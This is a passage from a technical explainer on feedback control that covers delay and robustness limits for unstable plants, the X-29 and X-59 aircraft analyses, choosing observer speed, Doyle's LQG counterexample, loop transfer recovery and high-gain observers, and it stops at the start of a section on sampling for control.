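A bicycle with rear-wheel steering shows what this means in practice. The Lund lecture models one whose unstable pole is about 2.6 per second and whose zero is about 3.3 times its speed in metres per second. At about 0.8 metres a second the two coincide. Åström gives a lower limit on the sensitivity peak for such plants:

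Ms ≥ (z + p)/|z − p|

For the bicycle this limit is about 2.3 at 2 metres a second and 1.4 at 5 metres a second, so it should be much easier to ride at speed than to start. Åström says the US Department of Transportation commissioned a safe motorcycle with rear-wheel steering, but nobody could ride it.

### What remains unsolved for several unstable poles

When a plant has several unstable poles, each real pole p limits the delay margin to at most 2/p, so the fastest real pole gives the lowest of these limits. The true limit may be lower still, and there is no known general method for calculating it exactly. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) notes that the corresponding problems for gain and phase margin are completely solved, while finding the maximum delay margin is still an open problem.

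Researchers have therefore tried to close the gap from below by finding delays that some controller is certain to tolerate. The approach that Ringh and colleagues build on treats the delay as an unknown change to the plant. At each frequency, a delay between 0 and τ can alter the returning wave by at most a known amount. If that amount times the size of T stays below 1 at every frequency, the loop is stable for every delay in that range. A computer then searches for the largest τ at which some controller passes this test. A controller that fails the test may still keep the loop stable.

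How much the refinement helps depends on the plant. With one unstable pole and a zero above it, the guaranteed delay comes close to Middleton and Miller's ceiling, which is known to be exact in this case. If the zero is below the pole, the true limit is unknown. With two real unstable poles, one at 0.2 per second and the other between 0.1 and 3, the refinement raised the previous guarantee by between 0.19% and 2.9%. A designer with such a plant knows one delay that some controller can tolerate and a longer one that no LTI controller can.

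### The limits in doubling times

For a single real unstable pole, the main values of pτ are:

| pτ | Delay in doubling times | Least possible Ms | What happens at this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.39 | Åström's upper limit for a robust design |
| 0.69 | 1.00 | 2.00 | Keeping Ms below 2 becomes impossible |
| 1 | 1.44 | 2.72 | Proportional control of x′ = px + u fails |
| 2 | 2.89 | 7.39 | No LTI controller can cover every delay up to this one |

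In practice, the total delay should be no more than about half the time a deviation takes to double. A loop with a delay of one or two doubling times might be stable in theory, but small errors in the model could make it fail.

Åström applies his rule to balancing a stick. The unstable pole is p = √(g/ℓ), so the requirement pτ < 0.33 becomes

ℓ > gτ²/0.33²

With g = 9.81 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is about 90τ², which he rounds up to 100τ². He puts the lag of the human nervous system at 0.07 seconds, which gives a minimum length of 0.44 metres, or about half a metre with the rounded formula. A camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance a stick about 4 centimetres long. Because the minimum length is proportional to the square of the delay, halving the delay allows a stick a quarter as long.

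The rule leaves a wide safety margin. At a lag of 0.07 seconds, pτ doesn't reach 2 until the stick is 1.2 centimetres long. Between 1.2 and 44 centimetres, a stabilizing controller is possible in theory, but control gets steadily less robust as the stick gets shorter.

If pτ is too high, retuning won't help. As Åström points out, changing a plant's poles means redesigning the plant, but moving or adding sensors can change its delays and zeros. In *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997) give the example of a pendulum balanced on a moving carriage. Measurements of the carriage's position are enough in principle to estimate the pendulum's angle, but any such estimate has a sensitivity peak of at least 40 decibels, a factor of 100. They conclude that the designer should measure the angle directly instead of looking for a better estimator.

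### When the actuator reaches its limit

All these limits assume that the actuator can push as hard as the controller commands. Stein (1989) warned in his lecture *Respect the Unstable* that a controller with a limited actuator can stabilize an unstable plant only within a limited region.

The one-line plant shows why. If the correction u can't exceed U in either direction, then once the deviation passes U/p the plant's own growth outruns the strongest possible correction. With a delay, the deviation grows by a factor of e^(pτ) before the correction arrives, so it must start below

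(U/p) e^(−pτ)

At pτ = 0.33 this is 72% of what the actuator could handle without delay, at pτ = 1 it is 37%, and at pτ = 2 it is 14%.

A limit on how fast the actuator can move has a similar effect. In the published version of the lecture, Stein (2003) simulates an aircraft controller with such a limit and gives it commands of increasing size. The aircraft follows small commands stably, though it overshoots by about 100%. Once a command is large enough to drive the actuator to its maximum speed, a slightly larger one makes the aircraft diverge. A linear analysis doesn't reveal this, because its stability margins are the same for commands of any size.

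### Bode's sensitivity integral

So far, only the delay has limited the loop's speed. Motors, sensors and flexible structures also slow real loops, and Hendrik Bode's 1940s work on feedback amplifiers is more useful for these.

Write |S(iω)| for the factor by which feedback changes a disturbance of frequency ω. Values below 1 mean that feedback reduces the disturbance, and values above 1 mean that it makes it worse. For a stable closed loop,

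∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

where the integral covers all frequencies from zero to infinity. Bode's original result was for loops with no unstable poles, where the total is zero. As *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) sets out, it requires a loop gain that falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, which is true of most physical loops. Later researchers extended it to unstable plants.

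The integral works like a conservation law. If a controller reduces disturbances at some frequencies, it must amplify them at others, which engineers call the *waterbed effect*. For an unstable plant, the integral equals πp, which is positive, so amplification has to outweigh reduction. Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared a designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but can't get rid of it.

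Nearly all the dirt has to go below a frequency that Stein called the *available bandwidth*, Ωa, because real hardware behaves predictably only up to that frequency. Spreading the dirt over the infinitely many higher frequencies, in a layer too thin to matter, would require what Stein described as precise control of the loop's response over a very wide range. Above Ωa, the designer can only keep the loop gain small.

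### Stein's estimate for the X-29

The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so any upward pitch of the nose produced more lift, which pitched the nose up further. Its designers accepted this instability to gain efficiency at supersonic speeds, but the instability was much stronger at subsonic speeds. Stein put the unstable pole at up to 6 per second, so a deviation could double in as little as 0.12 seconds.

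Several teams tried and failed to meet the military requirement for a phase margin of 45 degrees. According to Stein, they argued for a long time before accepting that the aircraft itself was the problem. He showed that they could have learned this at the start from a short calculation.

He assumed a simple shape for |S|. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω1, the highest frequency at which the loop should perform well. It then stays at Ms up to Ωa, and equals 1 above that. The part below Ω1 contributes Ω1(ln Ms − 1) to the integral, and the flat part contributes (Ωa − Ω1) ln Ms. Setting the total equal to πp gives

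Ωa ln Ms − Ω1 = πp, so Ms = exp((πp + Ω1)/Ωa)

With p = 6, Ω1 = 3 and Ωa = 40 radians a second, Ms is 1.73, but it must be at most 1.31 to guarantee a phase margin of 45 degrees. Stein built a realistic loop with roughly this shape, and its phase margin was 35 degrees. The X-29 flew only after its sponsors relaxed the requirement. Stein concluded that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

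### NASA's re-examination

Stein's estimate depends heavily on Ωa. If Ωa is 20 radians a second instead of 40, the same formula gives an Ms of 2.98. In the NASA study *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer checked where the figure of 40 came from.

Stein had attributed the limit on the X-29's available bandwidth to bending of the fuselage and the flight computer's sampling rate. Grauer found that the structural vibrations started at about 70 radians a second, and that the computer was fast enough even though it handled each control axis only 40 times a second. The main restriction was the actuator, whose response began to fall off at about 20 radians a second. The actuator alone would have allowed a bandwidth of about 25 radians a second. The sensor and filters reduced this to 16, and a *lead network*, a part of the controller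 that offsets lag, raised it to 40.

The figure of 40 was about right, but for a different reason, which weakens the method. Stein treated the available bandwidth as a property of the hardware that a designer could know in advance. Grauer showed that it also depends on the controller, which doesn't exist yet when the estimate would be most useful. He writes that engineers early in the project should probably have used the actuator's figure of 20, which would have made the aircraft look worse than it was.

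Grauer also calculated the margins from detailed linear models of the X-29. The table adds the phase margin that each Ms guarantees, 2 arcsin(1/(2Ms)), and the delay margin, φ/ωc.

| Speed and control system | p (per second) | Ms | Guaranteed phase margin | Actual phase margin | ωc (rad/s) | Delay margin (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, digital | 1.51 | 1.3 | 45° | 49.2° | 4.4 | 195 |
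| Mach 0.26, analogue backup | 1.52 | 1.3 | 45° | 45.6° | 3.1 | 257 |
| Mach 0.7, digital | 2.86 | 1.8 | 32° | 45.0° | 8.8 | 89 |
| Mach 0.7, analogue backup | 3.05 | 1.7 | 34° | 39.2° | 9.1 | 75 |
| Mach 0.9, digital | 5.12 | 2.7 | 21° | 35.0° | 14.3 | 43 |
| Mach 0.9, analogue backup | 5.18 | 2.0 | 29° | 35.4° | 10.9 | 57 |

At Mach 0.9, the digital system's loop could take only another 43 milliseconds of delay before becoming unstable, about a third of a doubling time. If every command came one computer cycle late, that would use up 25 of those milliseconds. From Mach 0.26 to Mach 0.9, the digital system's phase margin falls by less than a third, but its delay margin falls by more than three quarters because the faster plant needs a faster loop.

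Stein's formula with Ωa = 40 and Ω1 = 3 gives an Ms of 1.61 for the digital system at Mach 0.9, but the detailed model gives 2.7. The error comes from the simplified shape and the guessed bandwidth, not the integral. Grauer evaluated the integral numerically for one of the models and got π times the unstable pole to every decimal place shown.

Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, a supersonic aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to produce a quieter sonic boom. At its worst it is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a pole of about 3.1 per second. But its structure starts to vibrate at about 33 radians a second, roughly half the X-29's figure, which leaves the controller less usable bandwidth. When he assumed an available bandwidth of 25 radians a second, a plausible guess, the X-59 looked more robust than it did in models of 203 flight conditions. Curves fitted to those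 models suggested that it might have trouble meeting the usual margins. The gain and phase margins he calculated directly were acceptable, but the project had by then lowered its requirements from the general military ones.

He concludes that Stein's analysis gives useful insight into what makes an unstable aircraft hard to control, but is too imprecise to set design limits, for which he recommends detailed models and simulation. The estimate is still useful as an early warning. If a few minutes' arithmetic gives an Ms of 3, the engineers should study the plant carefully before they commit to it.

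### Was a phase margin of 45 degrees impossible?

Åström makes a stronger claim about the X-29. He represents the aircraft by an unstable pole at 6 and a right-half-plane zero at 26, both in radians a second. His formula for such plants then gives

Ms ≥ (26 + 6)/(26 − 6) = 1.6

He puts this into 2 arcsin(1/(2Ms)) and gets 36 degrees. He concludes that 45 degrees was impossible and that this simple calculation could have saved millions of dollars.

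The conclusion doesn't follow, because 2 arcsin(1/(2Ms)) is the smallest phase margin a loop with that Ms can have. A high Ms lowers this guaranteed minimum, but the actual margin can be larger. In Grauer's models, the digital system at Mach 0.7 has an Ms of 1.8, which guarantees a phase margin of only 32 degrees, but its actual margin is 45 degrees.

The largest possible phase margin for Åström's simplified plant follows from a formula in Mao and colleagues. For a plant with one unstable pole p and one zero z, the best that any LTI controller can do is

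2 arccos(2√(z/p)/(1 + z/p))

With z = 26 and p = 6, this is 77 degrees. A proportional controller can reach half of that, 38.7 degrees, and Mao and colleagues show that adding integral action doesn't raise the maximum. So neither kind of controller can reach 45 degrees, though other LTI controllers can.

The 77 degrees apply to a plant with no actuator lag or structural vibration and a controller designed for phase margin alone, so they don't show that the X-29 could have met the 45-degree requirement. At Mach 0.9, where the aircraft was most unstable, both of its control systems had phase margins of about 35 degrees in Grauer's models, and Stein reports that none of the design teams found an acceptable controller. Their experience is good evidence that 45 degrees was impractical with that hardware, but Åström's calculation doesn't prove it was impossible.

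## Choosing how fast the observer should be

A higher observer gain L makes the estimate converge faster but also makes it more sensitive to sensor noise. The gain also affects how much model error and delay the whole loop can tolerate.

### The separation principle

Suppose a designer has chosen the feedback u = −Kx for a linear plant, where K is a row of gains. The sensors don't measure all of x, so the controller uses the estimate instead: u = −Kx̂. With e = x − x̂ for the estimation error, the plant and the error obey

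x′ = (A − BK)x + BKe

e′ = (A − LC)e

The second equation doesn't contain x, so the estimation error acts on the plant as a disturbance that fades regardless of the plant's state. The poles of the whole loop are those of A − BK, which the controller sets, and those of A − LC, which the observer sets. This *separation principle* lets a designer choose K as if the sensors measured every state, then choose L separately. Bernharsson and Åström add in *Pole Placement Design* that a change of target causes no estimation error, because the observer receives the same command as the plant.

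If the model is exact, a slow observer can't destabilise the loop by itself. Take the unstable plant x′ = px + u with p = 1 per second, a feedback gain of 3 and an observer gain of 1.1. The controller's pole is at −2 and the observer's is at −0.1, which makes the observer twenty times slower. If the deviation x starts at 1 and its estimate starts at 0, x grows to 1.35 in about a second and then fades over tens of seconds.

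The same loop becomes unstable if the actuator loses just over 6% of its strength, which the pole positions don't reveal. When the actuator delivers only a fraction m of each command, the error equation becomes

e′ = (A − LC)e + (m − 1)Bu

The command u depends on the estimate, so the estimation error now depends on the plant's state, and the controller and observer can no longer be designed separately. With an observer gain of 5 instead of 1.1, the actuator could lose 53% of its strength before the loop became unstable, compared with 67% if the state were measured perfectly.

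The principle is also restricted to linear systems, as the University of Illinois' *Separation Principle* stresses.

### Two to five times faster than the controller

The usual textbook rule is to make the observer's poles 2 to 5 times faster than the controller's, and some engineers go up to 10. According to the University of Illinois, the controller's poles then dominate, and the loop performs almost as it would if the full state were measured. In the time a controller mode takes to fall to 37% of its starting size, the estimation error falls to 14% if the observer is twice as fast, 5% if three times as fast and 0.7% if five times as fast.

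The rule compares the observer with the closed loop, not the uncontrolled plant. If an oven has a time constant of 100 seconds without control and 10 seconds with it, the observer's time constant should be 2 to 5 seconds. Comparing the observer with the uncontrolled oven would give 20 to 50 seconds, and the controller would then act on a poor estimate for most of each correction.

### A worked example

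The rule concerns how fast errors fade, so it doesn't determine how robust the loop will be. We can calculate the robustness for a *double integrator*, a plant whose input sets an acceleration and whose output is a position, such as a cart on a frictionless track. Its transfer function is 1/s², where s stands for differentiation. Substituting s = iω gives the gain and phase at frequency ω.

Let the feedback be u = −x̂₁ − √2 x̂₂, where x̂₁ is the estimated position and x̂₂ the estimated velocity. This puts the controller's two poles at a distance of 1 radian a second from the origin. To make the observer n times as fast, the designer uses observer gains of √2n and n². Putting the command into the observer's equations gives

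x̂₁′ = −√2n x̂₁ + x̂₂ + √2n y

x̂₂′ = −(1 + n²) x̂₁ − √2 x̂₂ + n² y

Eliminating the two estimates leaves one formula from the reading y to the command. Engineers call this combination of observer and feedback gains the *compensator*, and apart from the minus sign of the feedback it is

C(s) = [√2n(n + 1)s + n²] / [s² + √2(n + 1)s + (n + 1)²]

The plant lags by 180 degrees at every frequency, so the phase margin equals the compensator's phase lead at the gain crossover frequency. For n = 3, the loop gain is 1 at 1.16 radians a second. At that frequency, the compensator's numerator adds 65.5 degrees of lead and its denominator adds 24.2 degrees of lag, leaving a phase margin of 41.3 degrees. Dividing the phase margin in radians by the crossover frequency gives a delay margin of 0.62 seconds.

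| Observer speed n | Crossover (rad/s) | Phase margin | Delay margin (s) | Ms | Peak noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 33° | 0.74 | 2.07 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 37° | 0.62 | 1.85 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 41° | 0.62 | 1.63 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 55° | 0.68 | 1.20 | 11.0 |
| Infinite | 1.55 | 66° | 0.74 | 1.00 | No limit |

The last row shows the loop with perfect measurements of both position and velocity. UC Berkeley's *Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery* uses the same plant on a faster time scale, and its phase margins of 32.8 and 65.5 degrees match the top and bottom rows.

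Speeding up this observer doubles the phase margin but leaves the delay margin almost unchanged, because the crossover frequency doubles too. A faster observer would therefore barely help the loop tolerate a slow network. The effect depends on the plant. In an unstable example later in this section, a faster observer roughly doubles the delay margin.

Swapping the speeds of the controller and observer leaves the compensator unchanged, so an observer half as fast as the controller gives the n = 2 loop running at half the speed. The phase margin is still 37 degrees and the delay margin doubles to 1.24 seconds, but disturbances take twice as long to die out, even though the controller is as fast as before.

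### What speed costs in noise

The last column of the table gives the loop's maximum amplification of a ripple from the reading to the command. This maximum occurs near the frequency n and is close to n + 1 once n is 2 or more. Random noise spread over many frequencies is worse, because a faster observer also lets through a wider band of it. For large n, the typical size of the resulting jitter grows as n^1.5.

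The speed of the controller matters even more, because speeding up the controller and observer together by a factor of r raises the noise gain by r². With controller poles at 10 radians a second, a ripple of 1 millimetre in the position reading can produce a commanded acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared at n = 3 and 1.1 at n = 10.

At the extreme, a digital observer can be so fast that its error disappears completely after a few samples. Lund University calls this a *deadbeat observer*. For the cart, this means calculating the velocity from the last two position readings and allowing for the known command. If each reading has an independent error of about 1 millimetre and the sensor takes 100 readings a second, the velocity estimate is typically wrong by about 140 millimetres a second.

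An observer can greatly reduce noise compared with feeding noisy measurements of every state straight to the controller. MIT's *Noise Performance* (2024) makes this comparison for a propeller-lifted arm. It also finds much less noise in the arm's motion than in the observer's estimates, because the arm responds too slowly to follow every jitter in the command. The actuator still has to carry out those commands, so an engineer who looks only at the arm could miss wear on the actuator.

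Slowing the observer doesn't always reduce the error, either. A slower observer relies more on its model and on any other measurements that feed the model, and their errors then have longer to build up. MIT's *State Estimation with Luenberger Observers* (2026) works through a case with two noisy sensors in which the combined sensitivity to noise is

L + 1/L

for an observer gain of L. One sensor's noise contributes L and the other's contributes 1/L, so the best gain is 1, and both faster and slower observers do worse.

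The lecture then estimates the vertical speed of a magnetically levitated object in several ways. An estimator with no model of the magnet and a gain of 500 gave a noisy result. Reducing the gain to 100 cut the noise but made the response ring. Adding a reasonable model at the same gain improved the estimate, because the estimator could then use the measured current in the magnet as well as the measured position. So a better model can make a slower observer acceptable, and improving the model may be a better use of effort than tuning the gain. In the same lecture, errors in the model's coefficients contribute to the estimation error in proportion to 1/L, which is a reason to keep the observer fast when the model is poor.

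### When the ratio is right and the design is still bad

Bernhardsson and Åström give an example that follows the 2-to-5 rule but has almost no robustness. The plant is (0.5s + 1)/s², and the poles are well damped, with the controller's at 10 radians a second and the observer's at 20. The sensitivity peak Ms is 13, so an error of about 8% in the loop's response, at the worst frequency and phase, could destabilise the loop.

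The trouble comes from the plant's *zero* at −2, a value of s at which its transfer function is 0. The zero makes the plant respond more strongly than a plain double integrator at frequencies above 2 radians per second. All the poles the designer chose are much faster than that, and the compensator that produces them counteracts the zero instead of allowing for it.

Adding one more closed-loop pole at −2 fixes this. A controller with a factor of 1/(0.5s + 1) cancels the zero, leaving the double integrator from the worked example with n = 2, running ten times faster. Ms falls from 13 to 1.85, even though the existing controller and observer poles haven't moved.

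Making everything slow can fail in a similar way. In another example, the plant has a stable pole at −1 and the designer chooses closed-loop poles at only 0.1 radians a second. The controller then needs a negative proportional gain to slow the plant's natural recovery, and the maximum sensitivity, Ms, is 9.4.

Bernhardsson and Åström's rule is to place closed-loop poles near the plant's slow stable zeros and its fast stable poles, where slow and fast are relative to the bandwidth the designer wants. Unstable poles and zeros can't be cancelled this way.

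### Doyle's counterexample

Many engineers compute the gains by optimisation instead of choosing poles by hand. A *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, is the full-state feedback that minimises a weighted total of squared deviations and squared commands. The gains in the worked example are the LQR gains for a double integrator with equal weights on position and command and no weight on velocity.

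For plants with one input, LQR keeps the Nyquist curve at least a distance of 1 from the critical point. This guarantees a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, and the loop stays stable if the gain halves or rises without limit. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* compares three controllers that use about the same maximum command. The LQR design has a phase margin slightly above 80 degrees, against about 70 for pole placement and under 30 for a simple controller acting on the error and its rate of change.

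Such a loop seems to escape the waterbed effect, since it doesn't amplify disturbances at any frequency. This is possible because its gain falls only as 1/ω at high frequencies. The gain of real hardware eventually falls faster, so nobody can build exactly the loop that the guarantee covers.

Adding a Kalman filter to supply the state gives a *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller. Each half is optimal for its own task, and the separation principle guarantees that the combination is stable if the model is exact. Engineers in the 1970s wanted to know whether any of the LQR margins survived. John Doyle showed in 1978 that none do, with a plant that has only two states:

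x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The disturbance w has intensity σ, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The controller minimises the total of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² over time. Both feedback gains equal f = 2 + √(4 + q), and both filter gains equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now let the actuator multiply every command by m, where the filter assumes m = 1. The closed loop has four poles, which are the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. Stability requires all its coefficients to be positive, and the last two are

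d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

1 + (1 − m)df

The second coefficient is positive only if m < 1 + 1/(df). With q and σ both at 10,000, df is about 10,400, so a gain increase of 0.01% destabilises the loop. The first coefficient limits how far the gain can fall, and this limit also approaches 1 as q and σ grow. Doyle pointed out that designers often increased these weights because they believed this made their loops less sensitive.

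Skogestad has since gone back to the example, and finds the other end of the range more troubling. As q and σ approach zero, df falls only to 16, so the gain can never rise by more than 6.25%. No choice of the two weights gives an acceptable design. He also calculated the margins for several controllers with q = 1:

| Controller | Gain can fall to | Gain can rise to | Phase margin | Delay margin (s) |
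|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9° | 0.13 |
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 | 18° | 0.25 |
| LQG, disturbance only at the actuator, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9° | 0.13 |
| LQG, disturbance only at the actuator, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51° | 0.25 |
| LQG, disturbance only at the actuator, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 61° | 0.27 |
| LQR with both states measured | 0.47 | No limit | 62° | 0.27 |
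| Skogestad's PID | 0.33 | No limit | 46° | 0.08 |

Doyle's example is unusual because the same disturbance enters both states equally. If the disturbance enters only at the actuator, increasing σ restores nearly all of the LQR margins. The simple PID controller, which Skogestad tuned with his standard rules, also has good gain and phase margins, but it tolerates the least delay of any controller in the table.

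The LQR guarantee does not cover delay. With q at a million, the full-state loop has a phase margin of almost 90 degrees, but Skogestad found a delay margin of only 1.6 milliseconds, on a plant that takes 0.69 seconds to double a deviation. The delay margin is this small because the high gains make the loop cross over at about 1,000 radians a second.

It is less clear how much Doyle's result matters in practice. Skogestad notes that industry uses LQG almost everywhere, as part of model predictive control, and rarely mentions the problem. He wonders whether poor robustness is rare when engineers choose reasonable weights. But he objects to citing stability proofs for model predictive control, because most of them assume perfect measurements of every state. Doyle wrote that stable plants without unstable zeros can have vanishing margins too. This claim surprised Skogestad, who asked Doyle for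 examples.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *16.31 Feedback Control Systems* (2010) includes another cautionary example, an LQG controller that balances an inverted pendulum on a cart by measuring only the cart's position. The controller is stable in theory, but a gain loss of 0.8% or a phase shift of 0.36 degrees makes it unstable. According to the lecture, the choice of weights makes little difference.

Much of the poor robustness comes from the plant, which has an unstable pole at 5.6 radians a second and a right-half-plane zero at 5. For these values, the formula (z + p)/|z − p| from the previous section gives an Ms of at least 17 for any linear controller. The LQG design has a phase margin of 0.36 degrees, which implies an Ms of at least 160. A better controller could lower Ms somewhat, but getting it below 17 requires measuring the pendulum's angle as well, as in the pendulum example of Seron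 and colleagues.

### Loop transfer recovery

The improvement in Skogestad's table comes from a method that Doyle and Gunter Stein published a year after the counterexample. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) describes how to adjust an observer so that the loop approaches the one with full-state feedback, including its margins. Engineers call the method *loop transfer recovery*.

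Doyle and Stein treat the noise figures in the Kalman filter as tuning knobs instead of facts about the plant. The designer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the feedback gains K so that the loop with the full state measured has good margins.
2. Calculate a Kalman filter as if the disturbances entered through the actuators and the sensors had very little noise.
3. Compare the resulting loop with the full-state loop. If they still differ too much near the crossover frequency, assume even less sensor noise and repeat.

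The resulting filter is no longer the best estimator for the real noise. According to UC Berkeley, the procedure uses the same equations as an optimal design method but isn't one.

Full recovery requires the plant to have as many measurements as inputs and no right-half-plane zeros. As the filter becomes faster, the compensator comes to contain an approximate inverse of the plant, which is unstable if the plant has a right-half-plane zero. A delay of τ acts much like a right-half-plane zero at 2/τ, so a loop with a significant delay can't fully recover its full-state margins.

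With several inputs and outputs, the point where an error enters the loop also matters. University of Pisa's *LTR General Concepts* (2021) explains that an ordinary observer keeps the full-state margins at a point inside the controller, where real hardware errors don't occur. The procedure above restores them at the plant's input, where actuator errors enter. A mirror-image version from UC Berkeley starts from the filter and restores the margins at the plant's output.

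The worked example with the double integrator is a case of loop transfer recovery. An observer n times as fast as the controller is the Kalman filter for a disturbance n⁴ times as intense as the sensor noise. Raising this intensity ratio from 1 to 10,000 raises n from 1 to 10. The phase margin then increases from 33 to 55 degrees, and the peak noise gain from 1.7 to 11. At n = 100 the phase margin is about 64 degrees, but the noise gain is about 101, and few sensors are clean enough to justify that much amplification for about 9 more degrees.

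### High-gain observers and peaking

A very fast observer is also attractive when the designer has only a poor model of the plant, which is common with nonlinear plants. Khalil and Praly (2013), in *High-gain observers in nonlinear feedback control*, start with

x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = f(x, u) + disturbances

where the sensor measures x₁ and the designer may know little about f. A *high-gain observer* corrects the first estimate with gain α₁/ε and the second with α₂/ε², where ε is small. Its poles are proportional to 1/ε. The smaller ε is, the less the unknown part of f affects the estimate, and the observer can even use zero as its model of f.

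Making the observer faster causes a brief but very large error at the start, called *peaking*. Khalil and Praly demonstrate it on the double integrator, with feedback u = −2x̂₁ − 2x̂₂ and observer poles at −1/ε and −2/ε. The position starts at 1, while the velocity and both estimates start at 0.

When the position reading jumps from its expected value of 0 to 1, the observer accounts for much of the jump with a high velocity estimate, which peaks at about 1/(2ε). With ε = 0.01, the estimate reaches about 50 after 7 milliseconds, when the true velocity should still be almost zero. The command reaches about −100, compared with −2 if the controller had used the true state.

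A faster observer makes the spike briefer but taller, so the area under it stays the same. The spike therefore gives the cart a velocity of about −2 however small ε is. This is why Khalil and Praly found that the cart's path didn't approach the full-state path as the observer became faster, even though the loop was stable for every ε.

On a nonlinear plant whose instability grows steeply with the deviation, a kick like this can push the state beyond the region from which the controller can bring it back. Khalil and Praly credit a 1992 paper by Esfandiari and Khalil with showing that peaking can make a nonlinear plant's state go to infinity in finite time. A fast enough observer can therefore destabilise a loop that would be stable if the state were measured directly, so the separation principle fails.

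The remedy is to limit the command. In the example, Khalil and Praly cap it at 4 in either direction, which is more than the full-state controller needs. The capped command can change the velocity by at most 4 times the duration of the spike, and the spike gets shorter as ε shrinks. With the cap, the path did approach the full-state path.

This leads to a separation principle for a broad class of nonlinear plants. If the designer specifies in advance the region where the state may start, caps the command and makes the observer fast enough, the loop is stable and performs almost as well as it would if the controller measured the full state. The starting region can be any bounded part of the region where the full-state controller works. Unlike the linear principle, this result depends on the observer's speed.

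The result also ignores noise. For readings with an error of at most μ, Khalil and Praly show that the estimation error eventually stays below

c₁ε + c₂μ/ε

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the plant and the design. The first part comes from the poor model and the second from the noise. The bound is lowest at ε = √(c₂μ/c₁), where it equals 2√(c₁c₂μ). To halve it by improving the sensor, the designer would have to reduce the noise to a quarter.

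A fast observer amplifies measurement noise more when the plant has more states. If the sensor measures a position, noise in the velocity estimate grows as 1/ε and noise in the acceleration estimate as 1/ε². Astolfi wrote in a doctoral thesis that noise, peaking and numerical problems make the practical use of high-gain observers questionable. Astolfi, Marconi and colleagues (2018) later proposed a version that never raises the gain parameter to a power higher than two, however many states the plant has, and that limits the internal estimates to prevent peaking.

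Khalil and Praly also discuss changing the observer's speed during operation. An observer can start fast, when its initial error is much larger than the noise, and slow down once the estimate has settled. This works best if the designer knows bounds on both the noise and the plant's nonlinearity. Otherwise, an automatic rule may slow the observer too much, and the error can grow in sudden bursts before the rule speeds the observer up again.

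### A procedure for choosing the speed

A designer can choose the observer's speed in these steps:

1. Choose the closed-loop speed first, within the limits that the plant's delay and unstable poles set.
2. Start with observer poles about three times as fast as the controller's, and allow for the plant's slow stable zeros and fast stable poles.
3. Calculate Ms, the phase margin and the delay margin for the complete loop, with the observer and the real delay included. The margins of the full-state loop don't count.
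4. Calculate the largest gain from sensor noise to command, multiply it by the noise that the sensor's data sheet gives, and compare the result with what the actuator can stand.
5. Speed the observer up if the phase margin or Ms is poor, and slow it down if the noise is too high. Then repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Simulate a start with a badly wrong estimate and a limited actuator. The observer should receive the limited command, since that is what the plant receives.
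7. Change the plant's gain and delay by as much as they might vary in service, and check that the loop stays stable.

A loop that is already running gives signs of a wrong choice:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The command jitters while the plant is nearly still | The observer or the controller is too fast for the sensor | Slow one of them down, or fit a better sensor |
| The command jumps at start-up or after a gap in the readings | Peaking | Limit the command, and start the estimate from the first reading |
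| The mismatch y − Cx̂ keeps the same sign for long periods | The observer is too slow, or its model leaves out a steady push | Speed it up, or add the push to the states it estimates |
| The plant overshoots or rings, but not in a full-state simulation | The observer uses up too much of the margin | Speed it up and recalculate the margins |
| A small change of load makes the loop oscillate | The closed-loop poles don't suit the plant's own poles and zeros | Move those poles, whatever their speed ratio |

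The mismatch y − Cx̂ is also useful for detecting faults, but a fast observer increases its noise relative to the real signal, which can cause false alarms.

Sometimes no observer speed satisfies both the noise limit and the stability margins. Slowing the controller usually helps most, because the noise gain falls with the square of the loop's speed and the delay margin grows. An unstable plant limits how far the designer can slow the controller. If slowing it isn't enough, the best remedy is usually to add a sensor, so that the observer has less to estimate.

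## How often to measure and how much information is needed

Someone choosing a measuring rate has to check that the readings represent the signal accurately, come often enough for the controller to act on, and carry enough information to track an unstable plant. People often confuse these requirements, but a loop that meets one can fail another.

### Sampling to reconstruct a signal

A signal that contains no frequencies above f cycles a second can be reconstructed exactly from readings taken more than 2f times a second. This result is the sampling theorem, usually credited to Nyquist and Claude Shannon.

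Sampling too slowly causes *aliasing*, in which a fast wave looks like a slow one. *Computer Control*, by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, gives the example of two sine waves, at 0.1 and 0.9 cycles a second, that produce identical readings when sampled once a second. A controller that received these readings from a vibration at 0.9 cycles a second would correct for a slow drift that didn't exist. Software can't separate the two waves after sampling, so engineers put an analogue filter ahead of the sampler to remove the fast one. The filter adds a lag, which they have to count as part of the control loop's total delay.

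Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes one event in which a wrong sampling rate led a nuclear power station to operate above rated power and another in which it would have caused unnecessary reactor shutdowns. The guidance treats aliasing and response time as separate concerns and says protection systems should address both. It also notes that some methods its reviewers had seen for choosing a rate had little technical basis.

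The theorem isn't a rule for control because the reconstruction at any moment uses readings taken before and after that moment, and a controller can't wait for the later ones.

### Sampling to control

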